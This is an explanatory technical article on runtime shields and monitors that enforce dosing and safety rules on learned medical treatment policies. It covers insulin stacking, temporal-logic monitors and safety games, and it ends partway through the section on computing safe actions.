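# Runtime shields and safety monitors for learned treatment policies

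## Learned treatment policies and rules that span a course of treatment

A learned treatment policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps the available information about a patient to the next treatment action, such as how much insulin to give or how fast to run a drip. The policy acts repeatedly on the same patient, and the effects of its actions overlap. Many medical safety rules therefore apply to the whole course of treatment, meaning the sequence of patient states and treatment actions from the first decision to the last. A rule may cap the total daily dose or require a minimum interval between injections. A monitor is a program that follows the course of treatment and reports actual or approaching breaches of such a rule. A shield is a monitor that can also block or replace an action before it reaches the patient.

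### Two treatment problems

Much of the research on learned treatment policies deals with sepsis and diabetes. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Fluids may restore blood flow to the organs but can also overload the patient, and vasopressors also have risks. Each intervention changes the context of later decisions, and its consequences appear only as the illness unfolds (*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, 2026).

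Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues framed sepsis treatment as a learning problem in 2018, and later work has largely kept their set-up, which *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes. The data run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour blocks, so a course of treatment has at most 18 steps. At each step the policy picks one of five dose levels for fluid and one of five for vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The outcome is death within 90 days. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses dose levels that run from zero up through the quartiles of the recorded doses, and converts doses of different vasopressors to their noradrenaline equivalent. That study drew 19,418 adults from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. *medR* (2026)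 used the newer MIMIC-IV, left out short stays and records with large gaps, and kept 7,501.

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they depend on an outside supply. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator in which a policy recommends meals and boluses (single doses of insulin, to cover a meal or correct a high reading). The policy receives glucose-sensor readings, the meal history and an estimate of how much insulin has yet to act, and the simulated patient may decline its advice. In intensive care, nurses often give insulin as a continuous infusion. *Insulin4RL* (2026) compiles records of such infusions, in which the options are to do nothing, stop the infusion or change its rate, and decisions come at irregular intervals.

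Glucose limits in this field are mostly set at 54, 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) defines level 1 hypoglycaemia as a reading below 70 but no lower than 54. Level 2 is a reading below 54, where the brain's shortage of glucose begins to cause symptoms and the patient needs immediate treatment. The target range is 70 to 180, and time in range is the share of time glucose stays within it. For most adults, the association recommends more than 70% of time in range, less than 4% below 70, and less than 1% (about 14 minutes a day) below 54. Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, set a stricter goal of no time below 70 for hospital patients outside intensive care.

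### Learning a policy from records

Researchers usually describe treatment of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In the sepsis work, the state summarises data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the action is one of the 25 dose combinations. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

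A reward function assigns a number to each step. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards along the course. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Standard reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which would be unacceptable with patients in septic shock. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recorded courses. The policy that produced those records is called the behaviour policy, which in a hospital is how the clinicians treated their patients.

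*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes a tension in learning treatment policies from records. A policy that imitates the records stays close to the evidence but ignores how the patients fared, while one that maximises estimated value uses the outcomes but drifts toward treatments that can't be verified from the records. Neither learning procedure by itself rules out a particular sequence of doses.

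### Why a check on each dose is not enough

Rapid-acting insulin starts to work 5 to 15 minutes after the injection, peaks at 30 to 90 minutes and lasts about five hours on average, according to *Management of diabetes mellitus in patients with chronic kidney disease*. A glucose reading taken during that time reflects only the effect the dose has had so far.

Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL, acting evenly over four hours, and the target is 120 mg/dL. Ignoring food and the glucose that the liver releases, the correct dose at a reading of 240 is four units. An hour later, one unit has acted and the reading is 210. A policy that uses only this reading computes a dose of (210 − 120) / 30 = 3 units. This is less than the first dose, so any cap on single doses that allowed the first will also allow this one. But three of the first four units have yet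 to act, and they would have brought glucose down to 120. Adding three more, which clinicians call insulin stacking, would lower glucose to 30 mg/dL, far into level 2 hypoglycaemia.

Insulin pumps handle the problem by tracking insulin on board, an estimate of how much of the insulin already given has yet to act. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that assumes this amount declines linearly. If insulin acts for four hours, a bolus of 10 units leaves 5 units on board after two hours, and the pump subtracts those 5 units from the next correction. In the example above, the subtraction gives 3 − 3 = 0 units, the correct dose.

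The estimate depends heavily on the curve used to calculate it. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses the curve from Loop, an open-source insulin controller, with the peak at 55 minutes and the same four-hour duration. On that curve, about 2.4 of the 10 units remain after two hours, less than half of the pump's figure. The duration of insulin action also varies between patients, from 2 to 8 hours according to *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*. If the duration setting is too short, the estimate leaves out insulin that is still active, and the pump gives too much.

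Hospital guidance uses a blunter rule. To avoid stacking, Olsen and colleagues recommend a rapid-acting correction only if more than three hours have passed since the previous rapid-acting dose, or more than four hours for regular human insulin. They grade this advice as expert opinion, so a program that enforced the interval perfectly would be enforcing a sensible convention, and nobody has shown that harm begins at the cutoff. The rule is still typical of those that span a course of treatment, because a program can't check compliance from the size of a dose and needs to know when the last injection was given.

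Fluids given for sepsis also accumulate. Under a hypothetical limit of 5 litres in 24 hours, one litre in each four-hour step may look acceptable, but six such steps exceed the limit by a litre. An MDP state may omit this history. If the state contains only glucose, two patients with a glucose of 210 occupy the same state even if one has three units of insulin on board and the other has none. Their next few hours will be very different. Adding counters and timers to the state fixes this by recording the relevant history.

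### Average cost, risk per course, and no breach at all

A common way to make a learned policy safer is to add a cost to the MDP. In a constrained MDP each step has a cost C(s, a) alongside its reward, for instance 1 for each new hypoglycaemic event and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning then maximises the expected return subject to

E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. Kwon and colleagues use this form. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an offline version, which adds up the costs of a finite course without discounting and asks for a policy, learned from a fixed dataset, whose expected total stays under the limit.

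The E stands for an average over all the courses that the policy may produce, so good courses can offset bad ones. Suppose there are ten patients, the cost counts hypoglycaemic events without discounting, and the limit is d = 1. The constraint holds if every patient has one event. It also holds if one patient has ten events and the other nine have none, because the average is still one. To a doctor these are very different results. The American Diabetes Association treats recurrent level 2 hypoglycaemia as an urgent medical issue, but an average over patients doesn't show whether any one patient has repeated events.

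A stronger guarantee limits the risk in each course. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this constraint alongside the one on the average: the probability that the cumulative cost exceeds a threshold η must stay below a small number ε. If η is one event and ε is 5%, the ten patients with one event each pass, because none of them exceeds one event, while the group with all ten events in one patient fails, because one course in ten exceeds the threshold. If η is zero, both groups fail, and the evenly spread events look worse because every course exceeds the threshold. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a breach within one course before a limit on risk means much.

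A 5% risk averaged over a population may mean 5% for every patient, or 50% for a tenth of them and none for the rest. A guarantee for an individual patient therefore has to hold from that patient's own starting state.

The strictest promise is that no course contains a breach. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a constraint of this kind as

P[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1,

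where c is the cost per step and ξ the limit on its sum. With a cost of 1 for every premature injection and ξ = 0, the formula forbids premature injections altogether. This is within reach for rules about the policy's own actions, since a program can always withhold an injection. Rules about the patient's body are much harder. Glucose can fall below 54 after exercise or a missed meal whatever the policy does next, so any proof has to start from assumptions about what the patient's body can do.

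How well training constraints work also depends on the patients in the training data. Kwon and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms and found that policies that met their limits on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new simulated patients.

### Monitors and shields

A shield intervenes between the policy and the patient without changing the policy. In their survey of such methods, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) distinguish runtime monitoring, which observes a system's behaviour, from runtime enforcement, which also corrects it. Traditional enforcers step in only when the observed sequence would start to violate the specification. According to the survey, this may be too late with a learning system.

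*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car heading for a cliff. The controller has to brake long before anything abnormal happens and avoid every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. Insulin poses the same problem because nobody can undo an injection. A shield that waits for a glucose reading of 54 can only call for sugar or glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose). To prevent the low, the shield has to refuse the dose that would make the low unavoidable, perhaps an hour or two earlier, while the readings still look high. For that it needs some model of how glucose will respond.

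Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for a shield. At each step, a pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield inspects the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose a patient with sepsis is close to a fluid limit, and either of the two highest fluid levels would exceed it. A pre-shield removes the ten dose combinations that contain those levels and leaves the policy 15 to choose from. With a post-shield, the policy can still pick the highest fluid level with a moderate vasopressor dose, and the shield then has to find a substitute, perhaps the same vasopressor dose with less fluid.

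That substitute may be a poor one, because with less fluid available the policy might have chosen more vasopressor. A pre-shield allows that choice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review, suggests that a post-shield pick an action similar to the original, or the next-ranked action if the policy ranks its options. A post-shield is easier to install because it needs only the policy's output, whereas a pre-shield needs a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions. The review adds that a post-shield can disturb learning, because the policy may receive a reward for an action it did not choose. This drawback does not apply to a policy learned offline and then frozen.

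The shield of Kwon and colleagues resembles a pre-shield, but it does not remove dangerous doses as a strict shield would. It forecasts glucose for the policy's most likely doses and applies a finite penalty that lowers the probability of any dose with a dangerous forecast, so the policy can still occasionally select one.

With either placement, a shield should interfere as little as possible. Permissiveness measures how many harmless actions or policies a shield leaves untouched. It matters a good deal in medicine because withholding treatment can injure a patient just as excessive treatment can. A shield also needs a fallback action for when it rejects the policy's choice. The review mentions braking or landing, which suit cars and drones. In medicine, withholding treatment is only sometimes a safe fallback. Giving no insulin is reasonable when the danger is low glucose, but stopping a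 vasopressor may let the blood pressure collapse.

### Safety properties and open-ended goals

Shields enforce safety properties, a computer science term with a narrower meaning than "safety" has in medicine. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs within a finite sequence of events and nothing that happens later can undo it. The simplest kind is an invariant, which must be true at every step, such as "Glucose never falls below 54." The rule requiring three hours between corrections is also a safety property, although it refers to past events.

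A rule with a deadline is violated once the deadline passes without the required action. For example, the American Diabetes Association advises people who have taken carbohydrate for a low glucose reading to check again after 15 minutes. With a five-minute margin, the rule is violated if there is no new reading within 20 minutes, and a later reading does not undo the violation.

No finite record can prove a violation of the rule "the patient eventually comes off vasopressors," because however long the treatment has lasted, it may still end tomorrow. Computer scientists call such open-ended goals liveness properties. Shields have trouble with them because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, any intervention may be premature, since the policy might have reached the goal later on its own. A shield can still block actions that would put the goal out of reach, just as a drone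 must not drain its battery before it arrives. Another solution is to set a deadline, which turns the goal into a safety property, but someone must then justify the deadline.

A policy that never gives insulin will never cause hypoglycaemia, but it would kill a person with type 1 diabetes. Rules against overdosing must therefore be combined with rules that require treatment within a certain time, or with a reward that favours treatment. In the sepsis problem, death within 90 days can come long after the policy makes its last decision at step 18, so a shield can only enforce limits on doses and vital signs that doctors believe affect survival.

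### Origins of shielding

The idea of a runtime shield predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published work on supervisory control, in which a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the system below it. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. "Synthesis" means that an algorithm derives the shield from a formal specification, rather than a programmer writing it by hand.

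Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, extended shielding to reinforcement learning in 2017. They compute the shield in advance from the safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The amount of computation depends on the specification and the part of the environment relevant to it, not on how complicated the learned policy is. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related design that uses a theorem prover. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers first tried shields on computer games and only recently moved on to robots and self-driving cars.

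The coarse model can omit much detail, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment might do. A map of buildings can meet that condition for a drone, but the condition is much harder to meet with a model of one patient's glucose, because glucose also responds to illness, exercise and meals that nobody has recorded.

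## How a monitor remembers what a treatment rule needs

A shield that enforces rules about a whole course of treatment has to remember some of what has already happened. Keeping the full record would always suffice, but the record grows at every step, and most of it has no bearing on any given rule. A monitor therefore keeps a short summary, its monitor state, and updates it after each step:

qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, oₜ).

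Here qₜ is the monitor state at step t, oₜ is what the monitor observes at that step (a dose, a new reading, an alarm), and δ is a fixed update rule. If q summarizes the history that a treatment rule depends on, the rule becomes an invariant on the current value of q, and the shield can check a proposed dose without rereading the record.

### Four rules and the memory they need

A monitor needs only one counter to track a lifetime dose cap, because the dates of earlier doses don't matter. Doctors set such caps for some chemotherapy drugs that damage the heart. The monitor adds each dose to a running total c, and the shield blocks any dose that would break the invariant c ≤ C, where C is the cap.

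A rule that sets a minimum interval between doses needs one timer, which counts the hours since the last dose. If the rule requires n hours, the timer can stop at n, because any longer wait also satisfies the rule. This keeps the number of possible timer values small however long the treatment lasts.

A rolling cap, such as a limit on the total dose in any 24 hours, needs more than a counter. A counter can record that a patient has had 3 g in the last day, but the next few decisions also depend on when the oldest of those grams leaves the 24-hour window. The monitor has to store the time and size of each recent dose and delete each entry once it is a day old.

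A monitor needs a countdown to track a deadline. Suppose a rule says to recheck glucose within 20 minutes of treating a low, and the monitor runs every five minutes. The low sets the countdown to 4, each step subtracts 1, and a new reading clears it. A second low during the countdown must not reset it, or repeated lows would keep postponing the check. Blocking doses doesn't get glucose rechecked, so the monitor also needs a way to raise an alarm or take the reading itself.

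### A rule as a formula and as an automaton

Programmers can write these updates by hand. To derive them automatically, researchers first state the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1970s. LTL adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step, and F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step. X φ means that φ is true at the next step, and φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

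A pure-past version of the logic has counterparts to these operators for earlier steps. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), Y φ ("yesterday") means that φ was true one step ago, and H φ ("historically") means that φ has been true at every step so far. The formula φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some step and φ has been true at every step after it.

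Let d mean "the patient receives a dose this hour". A minimum interval of four hours between doses is then

H(d → ¬(Y d ∨ YY d ∨ YYY d)).

In words, whenever there was a dose, there was none in any of the three hours before. A program can translate this formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state and exactly one next state for each possible observation. Here the automaton has five states and starts in "ready":

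| Monitor state before the decision | Next state without a dose | Next state with a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ready (last dose at least 4 hours ago, or none) | Ready | 1 hour since dose |
| 1 hour since dose | 2 hours since dose | Breach |
| 2 hours since dose | 3 hours since dose | Breach |
| 3 hours since dose | Ready | Breach |
| Breach | Breach | Breach |

The first four states are the timer, and the fifth records that someone has broken the rule. A shield blocks a dose whenever the last column leads to "breach".

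The future-time version of the rule is G(d → (X¬d ∧ XX¬d ∧ XXX¬d)), but it wrongly counts as broken if treatment stops within three hours of a dose. This is because the last step has no next step, so any formula that begins with X is false there. Replacing X with the "weak next" operator, which *DeepDFA* (2026) defines as ¬X¬φ, fixes this because weak next is true when no next step exists.

On finite courses, future-time and past-time logic can express the same rules. But a future-time formula refers to steps that have yet to happen, while De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti point out that the history so far is enough to evaluate a past-time formula. The monitor can even reduce that history to a few bits. Suppose every correction dose of insulin requires a glucose reading taken since the previous dose. With d for "correction dose" and g for "new reading", the rule is H(d → Y(¬d S g)). De Giacomo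 and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a passenger who must pay a fare before each bus ride. The monitor stores one bit for the inner part, ¬d S g. After each step, the bit is true if there was a reading at that step, or if it was already true and there was no dose.

### Paracetamol every hour

Suppose a policy decides every hour whether to give 0 or 1 g of paracetamol, with at least 4 hours between doses and at most 4 g in any 24 hours. (These numbers are illustrative, not dosing advice.) The current hour and the previous 23 make up one 24-hour window. Each of those previous 23 hours either had a dose or did not, which gives 2²³ = 8,388,608 raw histories.

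Very few of them obey the rules. The number of ways to place k doses in 23 hours, at least four hours apart, is the binomial coefficient C(23 − 3(k − 1), k), because each gap between doses uses up three hours. For zero, one, two, three and four doses this gives

1 + 23 + 190 + 680 + 1,001 = 1,895.

Some of these histories can share one monitor state because they permit exactly the same future doses. For example, if the only previous dose was 12 hours ago, the monitor can forget it. That dose could matter only if four more fell within 24 hours of it. The soonest that four more can be given is now and after 4, 8 and 12 hours, and by the last of these the old dose is 24 hours old and no longer counts. In general, the monitor needs to know only the earliest hour at which each of the next four doses could be given. Two histories with the same four numbers are interchangeable, and the 1,895 histories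 produce 990 different sets of four.

A running monitor can store the times of the last four doses instead of a list of 990 states. It can then allow a new dose if the latest was at least 4 hours ago and the fourth-latest at least 24 hours ago. The list matters for analysis in advance, when an algorithm has to consider every situation that could arise.

A simpler rule would require 6 hours between doses. Four gaps of 6 hours add up to 24, so five doses can never fall in the same window, and the monitor doesn't have to check the daily cap separately. It needs only a timer with six values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and 6 or more). But this rule is stricter. A patient who has a dose at 8:00 and is in pain again at noon has to wait until 14:00, although the original rules allow a dose at noon. Only 533 of the 1,895 histories that the original rules permit also satisfy the 6-hour rule. This count does not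 measure how many real patients would have to wait, which depends on when they need the drug.

The monitor's starting value also matters. If the policy takes over a patient whose recent doses are unknown, a cautious shield starts from the worst case. If earlier staff followed both rules, that means doses 1, 5, 9 and 13 hours ago, and the shield must withhold paracetamol for 11 hours. If they may have broken the rules, the patient could have received all four grams an hour ago, and the wait is 23 hours. Phoning the previous ward to ask about recent doses could avoid most of that wait.

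### The product model and its size

A monitor shows what a proposed dose does to the rule's counters and timers. To look further ahead, an algorithm needs a model in which the patient and the monitor change together. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, give the standard construction, known as the product. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a patient state and a monitor state. With a deterministic monitor, the probabilities are

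P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, o), and 0 otherwise,

where P is the patient model and o is what the monitor observes. In their version o comes from labels on the patient's state, such as "glucose below 70". For a dosing rule it must include the dose as well.

The product restores the Markov assumption because two patients with the same glucose but different amounts of insulin on board are now represented by different pairs. It also reduces a rule about history to a short requirement that the system never enter a pair whose second member is "breach". An algorithm can then search the product for actions that keep a breach avoidable. If the rule tolerates some risk, the state can also include the remaining risk allowance.

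In some uses the automaton alone supplies a list of forbidden actions. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) deals with robots whose safety conditions change between stages of a task. For each automaton state, the program collects the conditions that lead to states from which success is impossible, then negates them to get that state's safety condition. Applied to the table above, the method would give "no dose" for the three waiting states and no condition for "ready". The robot then learns from data which actions will keep the condition true, so its compliance is not guaranteed even though the list is exact.

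The product can have up to |S| × |Q| states, where |S| is the number of patient states and |Q| the number of monitor states. With 1,000 patient states, the paracetamol monitor gives 990,000 pairs, excluding breaches. When there are several rules, their numbers of monitor states multiply. Ten independent rules with six monitor states each have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 combinations, which gives about 60 billion pairs with 1,000 patient states. This growth doesn't affect a running monitor, which stores only ten small values and updates each once per step.

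Rules about the same drug produce fewer combinations than the product of their separate counts. On its own, the daily cap on paracetamol allows 10,903 histories, and the four-hour timer has four values, which gives a product of 43,612 combinations. Most of these are contradictory, such as a timer at one hour paired with a record of no recent doses. Only the 1,895 histories already counted are consistent with both rules.

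### How fast automata grow

Automatically translating a formula can produce a monitor with far more states than this example suggests. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* shows that a future-time formula of length n can require 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, up to constant factors in the inner exponent, and that no translation can avoid this in the worst case. With n = 5 and the constants ignored, that is 2³², or more than four billion states.

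The two exponentials come from two translation steps. The first step usually turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. Where the formula depends on future events, this automaton branches, with different branches for different outcomes. A monitor cannot choose the right branch in advance, so the second step builds a deterministic automaton that tracks all the branches at once. On finite courses, each of its states is a set of the first automaton's states, so an automaton with m states can grow to as many as 2ᵐ.

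For a past-time formula, the number of states a monitor needs grows by at most a single exponential in the formula's size. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues explain this in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* with a result on languages read backwards. Informally, a monitor can update the truth of every part of the formula from the previous values and the new observation. If the formula has k such parts, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, so the limit is 32 when k = 5.

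The advantage depends on whether the rule is naturally stated in terms of the past. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that future-time and past-time logic can each express certain properties exponentially more briefly than the other. Converting a formula between them doesn't solve this, because the best known methods can increase its size triply exponentially, according to De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti. Dosing rules are mostly about earlier doses, so past-time logic suits them well.

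Recent work has improved the translations, but the worst case remains. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) handles formulas that mix past and future, with complexity that is optimal up to the usual factors. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) breaks future-time formulas into pieces that a program can translate and shrink separately, which can save a lot of time in practice. According to *DeepDFA*, the automata are often quite small.

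Neither logic has a counting operator such as "at most four", so the daily paracetamol cap, stated directly, has to rule out each of the 8,855 ways of having four earlier doses in 23 hours. A programmer could write the cap in a few lines that compare the current time with the time of the fourth most recent dose. For simple dosing limits, the handwritten monitor is easier to read and check. Formulas are more useful when several conditions interact and a person writing the automaton by hand would be likely to miss a case.

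### Events outside the shield's control

In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) begin with a handwritten automaton for the permitted sequences of actions. They add a violation state, which the automaton enters after any action it does not permit. A supervisor, their equivalent of a shield, then disables the actions that lead to that state. It can't choose or force an action.

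Some events are uncontrollable, meaning that even a supervisor cannot disable them. In one example, a factory robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up, and the delivery point holds one item at a time. The robot picks up an item while the delivery point is full, expecting a second robot to empty it soon. The second robot then breaks down, and the first may miss the deadline. A supervisor can enforce a rule exactly only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. Otherwise it can at best enforce a stricter rule, in this case that the robot picks up nothing until the delivery point is empty.

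Patients who take their own tablets create the same difficulty. A shield can't guarantee a limit of 4 g from all sources if a patient who has just reached the limit may take another gram. If the patient takes at most one extra gram in any 24 hours, the shield can keep the total within 4 g by limiting its own doses to 3 g. It still can't enforce the four-hour interval between doses, because the patient may take a tablet an hour after the shield has allowed a dose. Proving that the rule a doctor intends will be followed therefore requires assumptions about what everyone else does, as well as a proof about the shield's own actions.

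### Memory learned from examples

All of these monitors need somebody to write down the rule, but clinicians may recognise a dangerous course of treatment without being able to say exactly what makes it dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) train a program to learn such rules from courses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A "non-Markovian" rule depends on history as well as on the present state and action.

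Their model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers h from one step to the next. This list plays the role of the monitor state, but training determines what it contains. At each step the network estimates the probability that the course is still safe, and the product of these estimates gives the probability for the whole course:

P(safe) = ∏ₜ P(ψₜ = 1 | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ),

where ψₜ = 1 means that step t is safe. One very low value is enough to mark the course as unsafe, and this matches their definition, under which a course is unsafe if any part of it is. The policy also receives h, so it can be more careful after a worrying history.

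The tests used simulated control tasks. One walking robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit, and other machines could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, a script that applied the true rule labelled about 400,000 courses. The trained network classified 97–99% correctly. Policies that used it approached or met the target of having 90% of courses obey the true rule throughout. A version whose policy did not receive h did worse on three of the tasks, which suggests that the learned memory was useful.

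These results fall well short of a shield's guarantee. The target allows one course in ten to break the rule, and a classifier with an error rate of 1–3% can't prove anything about the next patient. The classifier may also become less accurate when a policy is optimised against it, because optimisation will favour any dangerous courses that the classifier mistakes for safe ones. The rules in these tests were also simple enough to monitor exactly with a list of the last 20 or 50 values. A learned memory is mainly useful when nobody can write the rule down, but then no script can produce the labels. Clinicians would have to supply them, and the MIMIC-III sepsis data contain fewer than 20,000 patients.

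A sensible design would use exact, hand-written rules for dose caps and intervals, and a learned model only for additional warnings. A mistake in the model could then cause a missed warning or a false alarm, but could not switch off the rules.

### How far a reading is from the limit

The rules so far are either kept or broken, but for glucose or blood pressure, doctors also want to know by how much. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that vary over time, using operators with time limits. In *Model Predictive Control with Variational Autoencoders for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Im, Choi and Cho (2024) define a basic statement as one of the form μ > 0, and G[a,b] φ as meaning that φ holds throughout the period from a to b. For example, if g is glucose, the basic statement g − 70 > 0 means that glucose is above 70 mg/dL.

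Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the measurements satisfy the formula and negative if they violate it. For "always" and "and", the robustness is the lowest value among the parts. Suppose glucose should stay above 70 for four hours and the readings are 110, 95, 82 and 90. The robustness is 82 − 70 = 12. A lowest reading of 71 would give a robustness of 1, and a lowest reading of 65 would give −5. A monitor can use the robustness to warn that the margin is shrinking before the formula is violated. Researchers have tried such monitors on simulated insulin controllers.

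This precision requires more memory. A timer started at the last low reading is enough to check whether glucose has been above 70 for the last four hours. To report the lowest margin in that period, the monitor has to store up to 48 recent readings if the sensor reports every five minutes.

The number can also be misleading, because ten minutes at 65 and three hours at 65 both give −5, though they are very different for the patient. Combining glucose with blood pressure means taking the lower of two numbers in different units, so somebody has to decide how many mg/dL are as serious as one mmHg.

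Im and colleagues use robustness for situations in which no action satisfies every rule. In their driving simulations, for example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass an obstacle. Their program learns from expert drivers how large a margin to require for each rule. The margin can be negative, which lets the car break the rule by a limited amount. Treatment involves similar conflicts, such as when a patient needs pain relief but has reached the daily cap. But margins learned from records would reproduce clinicians' departures from the rules, including mistaken ones.

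### Rules that no finite record can settle

A monitor observes only the part of a treatment course that has already happened. *From LTL to rLTL monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach with three verdicts: satisfied, violated and undetermined. Undetermined means that the course could still satisfy or violate the rule.

De Giacomo, Li and colleagues list four basic kinds of rule, and the kind determines which verdicts are possible. Safety rules are those that a finite record can prove broken. A guarantee, such as "the patient receives an antibiotic", must hold at some point, and a finite record can prove it satisfied. A recurrence rule requires something to happen again and again without end. A persistence rule, such as "blood pressure eventually stays normal without vasopressors", requires something to stay true from some point on. No finite record can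 settle a recurrence or persistence rule.

Mascle and colleagues report that 44% of the formulas in an earlier experiment could reach a situation in which no further observation would ever produce a verdict. This figure comes from software engineering and is weak evidence about medicine, where most dosing rules refer to the past. Mascle and colleagues note that a monitor can always handle properties of the past and present.

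The paper's solution, robust LTL, replaces "true" and "false" with five grades. For a requirement that glucose always be in range, these are: always in range; out of range only finitely often; in and out of range infinitely often; in range only finitely often; and never in range. A patient who starts treatment with high glucose immediately fails the ordinary rule, and later improvement can't change the verdict. Once that patient has a reading in range, a robust monitor can rule out the best and worst grades, leaving the other three open. With these grades, every formula from the earlier experiment allowed some informative verdict. But the monitor still can't determine from a finite record whether the bad readings have stopped for good.

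### Clinical guidelines in temporal logic

Ideally, a shield's rules would come directly from a published clinical guideline. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel, 2008) translates part of a guideline for general practitioners on type 2 diabetes into temporal logic. Under the guideline, treatment begins with diet. If that fails, patients with a body mass index of 27 or less receive a sulfonylurea (a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin), and those with a higher index receive a biguanide, such as metformin. The next steps are a combination of drugs and then insulin.

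One goal was to check that the guideline never recommends a redundant drug. The text alone was often insufficient for such checks because it covers what to prescribe but omits much of what the drugs do, so the checks also needed background knowledge from physiology textbooks. A typical formula has the form (G d ∧ r) → G(m₁ ∧ … ∧ mₙ), which means that if a patient keeps taking drug d and condition r is met, then effects m₁ to mₙ persist, such as a lower release of glucose from the liver.

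The study left out doses and exact times to keep the reasoning manageable. The original guideline text contains many of both. For example, it starts tolbutamide, a sulfonylurea, at 500 mg once a day, allows increases every two to four weeks, and sets a maximum of 1,000 mg twice a day. Omitting these details is reasonable in a study of the guideline's general structure, but the paper says it would have been wrong in the same group's work on newborn jaundice, where treatment depends on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A shield would need the omitted numbers to cap the dose and time the increases.

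The guideline also uses imprecise wording, telling doctors to change treatment if diet "fails" and to raise the dose "if necessary". An experienced doctor can work with that, but a monitor needs a yes-or-no test, such as whether glucose is above a set level after three months. Someone has to choose that level, and the formal proof then applies to that choice. Work by Shiffman and Greenes in 1994, cited by Hommersom and colleagues, had already used logic to find gaps, contradictions and ambiguous rules in sets of recommendations. Writing a guideline as a formula is useful partly because it exposes such problems before software depends on the guideline, but clinicians have to resolve them.

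## Proofs that harm can always be avoided

The strictest kind of shield uses the product model to check everything that could follow each dose. It must account for every event the patient model allows, however unlikely.

### The safety game

Computer scientists treat this problem as a game between two players. In each round, the shield chooses a treatment action, and the patient then chooses any next state the model allows. The patient wins if harm ever occurs. Real patients don't try to come to harm, but modelling them as opponents means that a winning strategy for the shield prevents harm under every response the model allows, including unlucky ones.

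*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard solution, which works backwards from harm:

1. Mark every harmful state as dangerous.
2. Also mark any state in which, for every available action, the patient has a response that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The states that remain form the safe region W. Let Next(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the shield takes action a in state s. The shield allows the actions

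A(s) = {a : every state in Next(s, a) is in W}.

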